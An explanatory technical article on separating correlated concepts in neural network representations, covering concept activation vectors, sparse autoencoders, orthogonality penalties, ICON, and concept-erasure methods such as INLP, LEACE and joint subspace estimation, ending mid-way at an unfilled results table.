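# Multi-scale and recursive decomposition of neural representations to separate correlated concepts

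## Concept directions, correlated concepts, and what scale and recursion mean

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for the input, called its activation. For example, a late layer of a common image classifier produces 2,048 numbers for a photograph of a gull, which a person can't interpret by reading them. Interpretability research tries to describe such vectors in human terms, usually by splitting them into parts that each stand for one concept. Multi-scale decomposition describes the same activations at several levels of detail. Recursive decomposition decomposes the output of an earlier decomposition. Researchers built many of these methods to organise concepts into hierarchies, and the methods may not separate concepts that occur together in the data, such as a species of bird and the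 landscape behind it.

### Concepts as directions

The obvious parts of a network are its neurons and its layers, and neither makes a good unit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review the evidence: single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while experiments that edit whole layers suggest that layers are too coarse. Most researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. The assumption behind this, the linear representation hypothesis, has a simple form in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field:

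x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each w is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one property in the input. A French sentence about a dog would have an activation close to the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction.

A concept's direction is easy to estimate from labeled examples. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. To find the direction for "striped", researchers run pictures that contain stripes and a random set of other pictures through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) prefer a variant that predicts the activations from the labels instead of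 the labels from the activations, since ordinary classifiers tend to pick up noise and unrelated features. With yes/no labels, the variant's vector points from the mean activation of pictures without the concept to the mean of those with it. Researchers use CAVs to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept, to add the concept to an input's activation, or to remove it.

Removal matters most for spurious concepts, which predict the class label in the training data but, unlike class-relevant concepts, aren't part of what defines the class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention that most ImageNet pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers. The flowers are spurious because they don't help define a butterfly, as its wings do. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*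 that band-aids in skin photographs appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that there is no cancer.

A network that relies on a spurious concept has usually learned the class-relevant one too. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training birds have the background that matches their type. Their classifier reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, but 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. Even a network trained on no mismatched pictures improved from 38.4% to 94% with the same change of background. The networks therefore contain information about the bird, although these accuracies don't show how the layer arranges it.

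### Two causes of overlap

Two concepts are entangled when their estimated directions overlap. Erogullari and colleagues measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between the CAVs, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors with the same direction. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, "beard" and "necktie" often appear together in pictures of men, and their vectors point in similar directions. Steering a portrait toward "necktie" may therefore also add a moustache.

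Such an overlap can have two causes, and Erogullari and colleagues invoke both without distinguishing between them. The network may store the two concepts along similar directions, or it may store them along well-separated directions that the estimate mixes because the labelled examples of one concept often contain the other. A better estimate solves the problem in the second case but cannot fully solve it in the first. If the true directions have a cosine of 0.8, projecting out the spurious one (deleting the activation's component along it) leaves only 60% of the length of the class-relevant one, however exact the estimate.

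### A worked example with two concepts

A toy case isolates the second cause. Let c stand for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and s for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Each takes both values equally often, and their correlation is ρ. Suppose the activation is

x = c·u + s·v

where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. This network stores bird and background with no overlap at all.

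Now estimate the bird direction as a difference of means. Among waterbirds the average of c is 1 and the average of s is ρ, so the mean activation is u + ρv. Among landbirds it is −(u + ρv). The difference therefore points along u + ρv. By the same argument the estimated background direction points along v + ρu. The dot product of these two vectors is 2ρ, and each has squared length 1 + ρ², which gives

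cosine = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

At ρ = 0.5, when bird and background match in three quarters of the pictures, the estimate alone produces a cosine of 0.8. It produces 0.55 at a correlation of only 0.3, and 0.99 at 0.9.

Removing the estimated background direction also distorts the bird signal. Projecting out the true background direction v would leave only the bird component, c·u. Projecting out the estimated direction v + ρu instead changes the component along u from c to (c − ρs)/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.8c − 0.4s at ρ = 0.5. The bird signal then drops from 1 to 0.4 for a waterbird on water and rises from 1 to 1.2 for a waterbird on land. The projection therefore weakens the bird signal on typical pictures and leaves a trace of the background, with its sign reversed, in the bird direction.

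A joint estimate avoids this. Regress x on c and s together, that is, find the vectors a and b for which c·a + s·b comes closest to x on average. The least-squares conditions are

a + ρb = u + ρv

ρa + b = ρu + v

and their only solution is a = u, b = v, for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. At ρ = 1 the two equations become the same equation. Every picture then has s = c and x = c·(u + v), so any pair of vectors that sums to u + v fits perfectly, and nothing in the data favours the true pair. Trouble starts before that point if the activations are noisy, because the variance of the joint estimate grows as 1/(1 − ρ²), to about five times its uncorrelated value at ρ = 0.9.

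The joint estimate also needs labels for both concepts, so someone has to know that the background is a problem before correcting for it. This is one reason to want decompositions that work without labels.

The amount of mixing also depends on the estimator. When there is no noise, a linear classifier that predicts c from x by least squares finds u exactly, since the component of x along u is c. With independent noise of variance 1 added to every coordinate and ρ = 0.5, it finds a multiple of u + 0.29v. The cosine between the bird and background vectors is then 0.53, lower than 0.8 but far from zero.

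In all these formulas, ρ is the correlation in the examples used for the estimate, which may differ from the correlation in the network's training data. A set of examples with every combination of bird and background in equal numbers has ρ = 0, and the difference of means then recovers u and v. Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy also uses a small balanced set, on which they retrain only the last layer of the classifier. Building a balanced set requires finding images of waterbirds on land.

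### Evidence for each cause

Estimating concepts from correlated data can mix them even when the network stays fixed, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, froze two language models, and varied only how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, coincided in the data used to estimate the concepts. Linear classifiers kept their scores up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond it. Because the models never changed, the decline came from the estimates.

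The flat stretch below 0.5 is weaker evidence that the concepts were separated than it looks, because the score was the correlation between a classifier's output and the true label, which can stay high even when the directions are mixed. In the toy case, a readout along the mixed direction u + 0.5v still correlates with c at 0.89 on data where bird and background are independent, although the two estimated directions have a cosine of 0.8. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues found that their learned features scored well as detectors of single concepts, but adding one of them to an activation often shifted several concepts at once.

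Evidence for overlap in storage comes from smaller models. Networks can represent more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), and because a space can't hold more mutually perpendicular directions than its dimension, some of these features' directions must overlap. Co-occurrence adds a reason for particular pairs to align. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then restore lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Every other word in the passage contributes to a word's reconstruction in proportion to the overlap of their directions. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, a positive overlap pushes the reconstruction toward the right answer, so there is no training pressure to remove it.

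How much this happens depends on how tight the compression is. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, related words clustered together. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. In a smaller test with 12 features, the features' directions became perpendicular once the network had 12 dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, in which features share dimensions because the data have that structure. Nobody knows the true features of a large trained network, so it is hard to measure how much each cause contributes in a real case like beards and neckties.

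Many experiments cannot show whether concept vectors overlap because of how the network stores the concepts or because of how the vectors are estimated. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, a small positive association appeared, and when red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly the same. Each version had its own network, so storage and estimate changed at the same time. In the second version, a standard test indicated that "red" pushed the network toward the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of that class's definition and the network misclassified none of the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. They concluded that the network probably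 did not use the colour and that the overlap between the vectors had produced a false explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders

Without labels, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. It has two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + a

The encoder, with its matrix E and offset b, turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers z. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of the matrix D form the dictionary, and x̂, the reconstruction, is a weighted sum of those columns plus an offset a. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

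‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalizes activity in z, which drives most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. L0, the average number of active entries per input, measures sparsity.

For the French sentence about a dog, a successful SAE might have thousands of entries in z, with only two above zero: 2.0 on a "French" direction and 1.5 on a "dog" direction. Each entry together with its dictionary direction is called a latent. Shi and colleagues distinguish a latent from a "feature", an underlying factor that the network represents, because whether latents match features has to be tested. Good scores on common evaluations are not enough to show a match, because in experiments cited by the survey, SAEs whose directions barely moved from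 their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. Interventions provide stronger evidence, such as setting a latent or direction to zero (ablation) and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

### Scale and recursion

A decomposition can be multi-scale in two main ways. It can follow the same inputs through several layers, or it can describe one layer with dictionaries of several sizes. A small dictionary might have one latent for "waterbird on water", while a larger one could have separate latents for the bird and the background. However, narrow dictionaries can mix correlated features (hedging), and in wide ones a specific latent can take over part of a general one (absorption).

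Recursion needs something to decompose again, and current methods use four different things.

- **A concept's examples at another layer.** Collect the pictures that strongly express a mixed concept, go back to an earlier layer, and decompose the activations of those pictures alone.
- **A learned direction.** Treat the dictionary directions of a trained SAE as data and learn a second, smaller dictionary that rebuilds them. A direction for "waterbird on water" might turn out to be a sum of two others.
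- **A residual.** Find one concept, subtract its contribution from the activation, and search what remains for the next.
- **A parent feature.** Split a general feature, the parent, into more specific ones that imply it, its children, as punctuation splits into commas and full stops.

One reason to expect finer levels to help is that they can use more directions. In the toy case with ρ above zero, suppose a decomposition can use only one direction. The best choice for reconstruction is the diagonal u + v, which merges bird and background and captures a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance, or 75% at ρ = 0.5. A second direction makes it possible to represent both.

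However, the fact that this is possible does not make it likely. Removing the diagonal u + v leaves a residual along u − v, the direction of disagreement between bird and background, so decomposing the residual yields a second mixture. Sparsity does not separate the concepts in the toy case either. A dictionary with one latent for each of the four combinations of bird and background reconstructs every activation with a single active latent, while a dictionary of u, v and their opposites needs two. The sparser description is therefore the mixed one, and recovering the true directions requires further assumptions about how the features occur.

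A second reason is that many image networks keep a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, and average over it just before the final classification. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied this averaging on images that join a photograph, which determines the class, to a handwritten digit, which is only spuriously correlated with it. They replaced each part with one from another image, measured how much the response changed, and computed the photograph's share of the total effect. The share was often near 50% for channels averaged over all regions, but mostly near 0% or 100% at single locations. In the network's predictions it was 69.9%, and retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 81.6%. When they also replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of locations, it reached 95.2%, about the same as in a network trained without the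 spurious correlation.

These images make separation easier because the photograph and digit never overlap. A colour cast from a medical scanner covers both the lesion and its surroundings, and Pahde and colleagues list such cases among the spurious concepts that no mask can cut out. The right unit for separating concepts is also uncertain. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks trained on Waterbirds and other image datasets form separate groups of neurons for the class-relevant and spurious concepts, whereas Chew and Wang found both concepts in the same channels.

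Different layers also represent the same concept differently. Nicolson and colleagues could not find vectors for "striped" at two layers that had the same effect on the network, even when they optimised one vector to match the other. An earlier layer may therefore separate concepts that a later one has merged. Using an earlier layer, or single image locations, adds information that the coarse activation may have lost. A larger dictionary, a second dictionary over the first, and a residual only redescribe the activations the method already had. If two concepts are perfectly correlated in those activations, a finer description cannot identify their directions without outside assumptions.

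## Forcing correlated concept vectors apart at one layer

One such assumption is that different concepts have perpendicular directions. Erogullari and colleagues build this into the estimation of CAVs by adjusting the vectors of many labelled concepts at a single layer together until every pair is close to perpendicular. The method doesn't use multiple scales or recursion, so it is the baseline that more elaborate decompositions have to outperform.

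### Classifier weights and Pattern-CAVs

Let Z be a table of activations with one row per picture, and t a column of labels, +1 for pictures with the concept and −1 for the rest. A typical classifier-based CAV is the vector w that minimises

‖t − Zw − b‖² + ‖w‖²

where b is an offset and the second term keeps the weights small. The Pattern-CAV is the difference-of-means variant that Erogullari and colleagues prefer. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, defined it as the vector that minimises

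‖Z − twᵀ − b‖²

The solution is the covariance of each coordinate with the label, divided by the label's variance.

The two vectors can differ a lot when coordinates share noise. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is just that noise. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first coordinate, so the concept's direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees away. The Pattern-CAV finds (1, 0) because the noise has the same mean with and without the concept.

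To test this on real networks, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into pictures, such as a timestamp in photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They ran each picture through the network with and without the concept to measure how the concept changes the activation. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, the Pattern-CAVs were closer to the measured change than the classifier weights were. But the classifier weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

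A Pattern-CAV is protected only against noise unrelated to the label. A second concept correlated with the label still shifts the difference of means, as the background did in the two-concept example.

### The orthogonality penalty

Erogullari and colleagues start from Pattern-CAVs and stack the vectors of all their concepts as the rows of a matrix C. If the rows have length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between the vectors, with ones on the diagonal. Perpendicular vectors would give the identity matrix I, so the method minimises

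L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the Pattern-CAV loss, and the second term sums the squared differences between the entries of CCᵀ and I. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 add 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 to this sum, because each pair appears twice in the matrix. The weight α balances the two terms. Setting it to zero leaves the Pattern-CAVs unchanged, while at very large values almost any perpendicular vectors satisfy the loss, even if they are unrelated to the concepts.

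A second weight, β, multiplies the entries for chosen pairs before squaring, so β = 100 makes a pair count 10,000 times as much as the others. A value below 1 reduces the weight of a pair that ought to overlap.

### Results on faces and synthetic birds

Erogullari and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA, which has 40 labelled attributes, and on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with labelled body parts. They introduced a correlation in FunnyBirds by giving 70% of the birds with a given beak type a particular tail type and splitting the remaining 30% among the other tail types. If the four beak types are equally common, the first beak and its usual tail correlate at about 0.53, close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

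They used the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and ResNet18 and judged each vector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept scores higher along the vector than a randomly chosen picture without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. After 300 rounds of optimisation, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly perpendicular on both datasets and both networks, and average AUROC had fallen only slightly. The AUROC of individual concepts changed more. On CelebA with VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most.

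Their measure of success, average orthogonality, is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between pairs of concepts. It can be high even when one pair is far from perpendicular. If two of 40 concepts have a cosine of 0.9 and all other pairs are perpendicular, the average orthogonality is still 0.999. This does not seem to have happened on CelebA, since the full table of cosines was also close to the identity matrix.

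The choice of α matters, but a wide range of values works. For VGG16 on CelebA, Erogullari and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Between about 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became perpendicular and average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At large values, AUROC dropped sharply.

They also used the vectors to edit portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that encodes a picture and can decode an altered version. Moving a portrait along the original "necktie" vector added a tie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. The adjusted vector added the tie with much less change to the face. They showed example pictures but did not report how often the edit worked.

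### Removing a timestamp with P-ClArC

The more relevant experiment removes a spurious concept. It uses Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced as a filter that needs no retraining. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) gives the formula

a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x)h

where a(x) is the activation, h is the CAV of the unwanted concept, and γ(x) is chosen so that the result has the same component along h as the average picture without the concept. Suppose that average is 0.2. A picture with a timestamp might have a component of 1.7, so P-ClArC subtracts 1.5h. A clean picture with a component of 0.5 loses 0.3h, although it has no timestamp.

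Every picture therefore ends up with the same value along h. If h also contains part of a class-relevant concept, that part disappears too, from pictures with and without the timestamp. Some other projection methods include a term to protect the class label, but this formula does not.

Erogullari and colleagues trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair in CelebA after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. To entangle the timestamp with a white box, they added the box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They measured accuracy on clean portraits, with no timestamps or boxes, and on an "attacked" set in which every portrait had a timestamp.

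They present the accuracies as a bar chart and describe the differences in words:

| Network | Attacked portraits | Clean portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Poor | Much better than on attacked portraits |
| P-ClArC with the original vector | Slightly better than uncorrected | Significant drop |
| P-ClArC with the adjusted vector (α = 1, β = 100) | Good | Good |

The box probably explains little of the drop on clean portraits, because those portraits contain no boxes. Hair colour is a more likely cause. The odds that a portrait is blond are 80 times as high if it has a timestamp. If one portrait in seven is blond, about 93% of those with a timestamp are blond, against 9% of those without. In a simple additive model, the timestamp's difference of means would contain 84% of the difference between blond and other portraits, but only 40% of the difference that a box makes. Removing this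 difference vector would remove much of the signal for the class.

"Blond hair" is one of the 40 original attributes, so the penalty also pushes the timestamp vector away from it. The experiment therefore tests whether the adjusted vector can remove a spurious concept while keeping a class-relevant one, and it did. However, the experiment used only one network and artificial artifacts, and the researchers knew which concept to remove. They also compared the adjusted vectors only with vectors estimated one at a time. A joint regression of the activations on all the labels would use the same information without assuming that the true directions are perpendicular, and it recovers both directions exactly in the noiseless two-concept example.

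Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared P-ClArC with four other methods, including Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining of the last layer, on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Adding edited pictures to the training data was the most consistently effective method. They also found that the validation sets contained too few pictures that break the correlation for choosing settings reliably. Choosing α and β for a new dataset may be unreliable for the same reason.

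### Whether the correct directions are perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a layer with many more dimensions than concepts has room for all the vectors to be perpendicular. But the correct vectors may still overlap. In Prieto and colleagues' small networks, words that often appear together had overlapping directions because the overlap helped with reconstruction.

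Some concepts are related by meaning, so their vectors should not be perpendicular. For example, CelebA's attributes include "no beard" and "goatee". Since a goatee is a beard, adding one to a face should move the activation away from "no beard", which perpendicular vectors prevent. A β below 1 can allow the vectors for such a pair to stay correlated, but the user has to know which pairs need it.

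If two true concept directions have a cosine of 0.8, the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Perpendicular estimates of these directions must have a combined error of at least 53 degrees, so at least one estimate is off by about 27 degrees or more.

Perpendicular estimates can also be wrong when the true directions are perpendicular. Take the bird and background example again with ρ = 0.5, but let the background be three times as strong:

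x = c·u + 3s·v

The difference of means for the bird now points along u + 1.5v, which is 56 degrees from the true direction u. The difference of means for the background points along 0.5u + 3v, only 9 degrees from v. The angle between the two estimates is 24 degrees.

Once both vectors are scaled to length 1, symmetric orthogonalisation rotates them away from each other by equal amounts, here 33 degrees each, until they are perpendicular. The bird vector ends up 23 degrees from u, and the background vector passes v and ends up 23 degrees beyond it, so both are wrong.

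This illustration differs from Erogullari and colleagues' algorithm, which balances the penalty against the Pattern-CAV loss. The error depends on the rule used to choose the perpendicular pair. If the two vectors keep their original lengths, so that the longer background vector has more weight, the nearest pair of perpendicular unit vectors is 14 degrees from the truth. With equal strengths, both rules recover u and v exactly. Two biased estimates determine the pair's rotation here, because the penalty is zero for every perpendicular pair and so can't determine it.

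Orthogonalising the concept vectors can seriously impair removal. Projecting out the orthogonalised background vector leaves 0.92c + 1.19s, in which the background still outweighs the bird. The unadjusted background vector would have worked better, leaving 0.99c − 0.49s.

In this example, orthogonalisation improves the weaker concept's vector and worsens the stronger concept's. That may be why it worked for the timestamp, if a timestamp changes the activation less than hair colour does. Erogullari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

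### What AUROC can detect

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for the correctness of a direction and suggest stopping the optimisation when it falls too far. In the example with unequal strengths, AUROC does not reflect the change in the directions. On data with the same correlation of 0.5 and no noise, orthogonalisation leaves it at 0.94 for the bird vector and at 1 for the background vector, although the background vector's error grows from 9 to 23 degrees.

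A balanced dataset would expose the error in only one of the two vectors. The bird vector's AUROC would fall to 0.75, compared with 1 for the true direction. The background vector would still score 1, because the background signal is strong enough for even a tilted vector to separate land from water.

AUROC measures how well a vector detects a concept, but removing the concept depends on the direction in which it changes the activation. In *Navigating Neural Space*, the classifier weights had higher AUROC than Pattern-CAVs but were further from the true direction, so choosing vectors by AUROC can lead to the wrong one. Comparing the same picture with and without the concept tests the direction itself. Removing the direction and measuring accuracy on pictures where the correlation doesn't hold also tests it, so the timestamp experiment is stronger evidence than the AUROC results.

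### ICON: evaluating all concepts jointly

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) argues that forcing vectors to be perpendicular fixes one symptom of a deeper mistake, analysing each concept on its own. Two of the paper's authors, Pahde and Samek, also worked on the orthogonality penalty. The criticism is fair in one respect, because although the penalty links the concepts, each concept's own loss still ignores the other concepts' labels.

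ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. It works as follows:

1. Put the labels for all concepts and the outcome into one table, and standardise the labels and the activations.
2. Find a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates that have the largest possible covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
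3. Subtract what this pair explains and repeat on the remainder, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between labels and activations.
4. For each pair, rank the labels by the size of their weights. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts the activation sum, and credit each label only with the variance it explains beyond the labels before it.
5. Add up each label's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. Report whatever is left as unexplained.

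The fourth step determines which concept gets the variance that correlated concepts share. Suppose one activation sum equals c + 3s, where c (bird) and s (background) each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The sum has variance 13. The background is assigned its share first and gets 12.25, or 94%, leaving 6% for the bird. If the two were independent, the background would get 90% and the bird 10%, so the rule comes close to the independent shares in this case.

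It does worse when the contributions are equal. For c + s, the label that comes first receives 75% and the other 25%, and the order depends on a tiny difference in weights. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine how to divide shared variance. They chose their rule to reduce false alarms, but it can make a weaker concept look less important than it is.

They first tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate the true importance of every concept. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the concepts' estimated and true shares of importance, so 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. At the two internal layers they examined, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the network's final output, an ordinary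 regression measure was slightly better, at 0.14 against ICON's 0.15.

Correlation had much less effect on ICON than on methods that score one concept at a time. Some concepts did not influence the images but were correlated with concepts that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear classifier assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimate grew by at most a fifth.

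An experiment on skin-lesion photographs comes closer to the timestamp test. Rane and colleagues trained VGG16 on photographs in which 40% of the melanomas had an artificial microscope border, then examined it on photographs that also contained timestamps. The training photographs had no timestamps, but in the new photographs timestamps and borders correlated at up to 0.95. In the last two layers, ICON assigned the timestamp less than 1% of the importance, while a score based on Pattern-CAVs stayed at about 9%.

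ICON also identified a shortcut that the researchers had not planted. A network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans reached 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the participants' sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

ICON needs labels and can't discover a concept that nobody has listed. It also assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, so its unexplained share mixes missing concepts with nonlinear ones. In the skin-lesion networks, that share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer. Because ICON only measures correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend following it with targeted tests.

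The activation directions that ICON finds correspond to weighted sums of labels, so ICON measures how much the background matters but doesn't supply a separate direction for removing a spurious background. Rane and colleagues leave to future work whether steering a network along ICON's directions would cause less collateral damage than steering with CAVs.

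## Removing a spurious subspace by repeated or joint projection

A network can represent a concept along several directions, so after P-ClArC or a similar method deletes one, a classifier may still be able to detect the concept from the others. The deletion can be repeated until no classifier succeeds, but this damages any correlated concept. For example, if the type of bird in an image helps predict the background, then making the background unpredictable also requires removing information about the bird.

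### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in 2020 as a way to remove protected attributes such as gender from text representations. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, treat it as the starting point for later methods. It has four steps:

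1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept from the activations.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, which leaves every activation with a component of zero along it.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project out its weights as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

The "nullspace" is the set of directions that have no effect on a classifier's output, and each round of INLP keeps only the part of the activation that lies in this nullspace. INLP is therefore a simple recursive method in which each round works on the residual of the previous one. It uses labels only for the unwanted concept.

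In 2022 Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued that removal based on such classifiers also destroys features that the task needs. Training pushes a classifier to use any predictive feature, even one that isn't part of the concept. Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with a network that tells cows from penguins. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier for grass can use the cow's horns, and projecting out the classifier's weights then removes information about horns.

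### The damage in the two-concept example

In the example x = c·u + s·v, where c represents the bird and s the background, the difference of means for the background points along v + ρu. Projecting out this direction removes a fraction ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the squared length of the bird direction u, which is 20% at ρ = 0.5 and 45% at ρ = 0.9.

INLP uses classifier weights instead of mean differences, and its first round removes less of u. In the noisy version of the example with ρ = 0.5, the background classifier points along v + 0.29u, so projecting it out removes only 7.5% of the squared length of u. Without noise, the first round removes none of u.

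The second round of INLP removes the type of bird as well. Removing v in the first round leaves c·u, which is the ideal result. But at ρ = 0.5 the type of bird predicts the background correctly 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, so INLP continues. The next classifier points along u, and projecting out that direction leaves nothing. With noise, whatever the first round leaves of the two concepts still predicts the background slightly better than chance, and the second round deletes it if there are enough examples to detect the difference.

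Holstege and colleagues observed this in a simulation with 20-dimensional vectors, in which one coordinate determined the task label, another determined the spurious label, and the rest were noise. They removed the spurious concept, trained a classifier for the task, and tested it on data where the two coordinates were uncorrelated. Accuracy after INLP was 83.7% when the coordinates were also uncorrelated in training, but 61.6% when their training correlation was 0.5. At that correlation, a classifier trained on the unprocessed vectors still reached 83.4%. INLP did worse with larger training sets, because more data made it easier to detect that the task coordinate predicts the spurious label.

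This also weakens INLP as a diagnostic tool. In amnesic probing, researchers remove some information from a network's activations and check whether its performance drops. A drop is hard to interpret if they also removed something else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) adds that INLP introduces random modifications, and proposes mean projection or LEACE as replacements.

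### Erasing a concept in one step

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) removes a concept without repeated projection. No linear classifier can predict a yes/no concept better than chance if the average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present, or equivalently if the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEACE as the eraser that meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible.

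In the noiseless two-concept example, LEACE subtracts s·(v + ρu) and leaves

(c − ρs)·u

This is uncorrelated with s, as intended, because the second term cancels c's covariance of ρ with s. In a balanced test set, however, the −ρs term leaves a trace of the background with its sign reversed, as projecting out the difference of means does. Retraining the classifier doesn't help, because the activation now contains bird and background only in this one combination.

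Here too, accuracy falls most on the typical pictures. If 90% of the training pictures match, ρ is 0.8, and the bird signal has size 0.2 on matching pictures and 1.8 on mismatched ones. With noise of variance 1, the best remaining readout correctly classifies 56% of matching pictures and 92% of mismatched ones, compared with 84% of both for the true direction u.

Holstege and colleagues found the same reversal on Waterbirds. When the background matched the bird in 90% of training pictures, the uncorrected network correctly classified 98.4% of landbirds on land and 77.5% of landbirds on water. After LEACE, the figures were 61.1% and 91.1%, and the network did worst on the kind of picture most common in its training data. After INLP, the classifier treated a water background as evidence for a landbird in one picture they examined with heat maps.

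### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege and colleagues' own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), uses labels for both concepts to protect the class-relevant one. It looks for two sets of directions, a spurious subspace and a task subspace, and requires every direction in one to be perpendicular to every direction in the other. This resembles the orthogonality penalty of the previous section, except that each concept may have several directions and the vectors are classifier weights.

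The basic step trains two logistic classifiers together, one for each label, by minimising the sum of their losses. The task classifier sees each activation only after the component along the spurious classifier's weights has gone, which makes the two weight vectors perpendicular in effect. The full algorithm nests this step in two loops:

1. Fit a pair of classifiers and test the task direction. If it passes, project it out of a working copy of the activations and fit a new pair. Continue until a task direction fails.
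2. Test the most recent spurious direction, which is perpendicular to all the task directions found so far. If it passes, add it to the spurious subspace, delete that subspace from the original activations, and return to the first step.
3. Stop when a spurious direction fails.

A direction has to pass two statistical tests. It must predict its own concept's label better than a constant guess does, which is essentially INLP's criterion, and better than it predicts the other concept's label.

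The second test prevents the collapse in the two-concept example. Without noise, the first pair of classifiers finds u for the bird and v for the background. JSE sets u aside as a task direction, accepts v as spurious, and deletes it. Then it tests u as a possible second spurious direction. INLP would accept u because u predicts the background 75% of the time, but JSE rejects it because u predicts the bird 100% of the time. This leaves c·u unchanged.

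Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on the last layer of networks they had fine-tuned on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the spurious concept was the person's sex. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether the first sentence contradicts the second, and the spurious concept was "!!" at the end of the second. They retrained a linear classifier after each removal. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of task and concept labels in a balanced test set, averaged over five runs, when the two labels matched in 90% of the training examples. RLACE is an adversarial method that trains a projection against a linear classifier trained to recover the concept.

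| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
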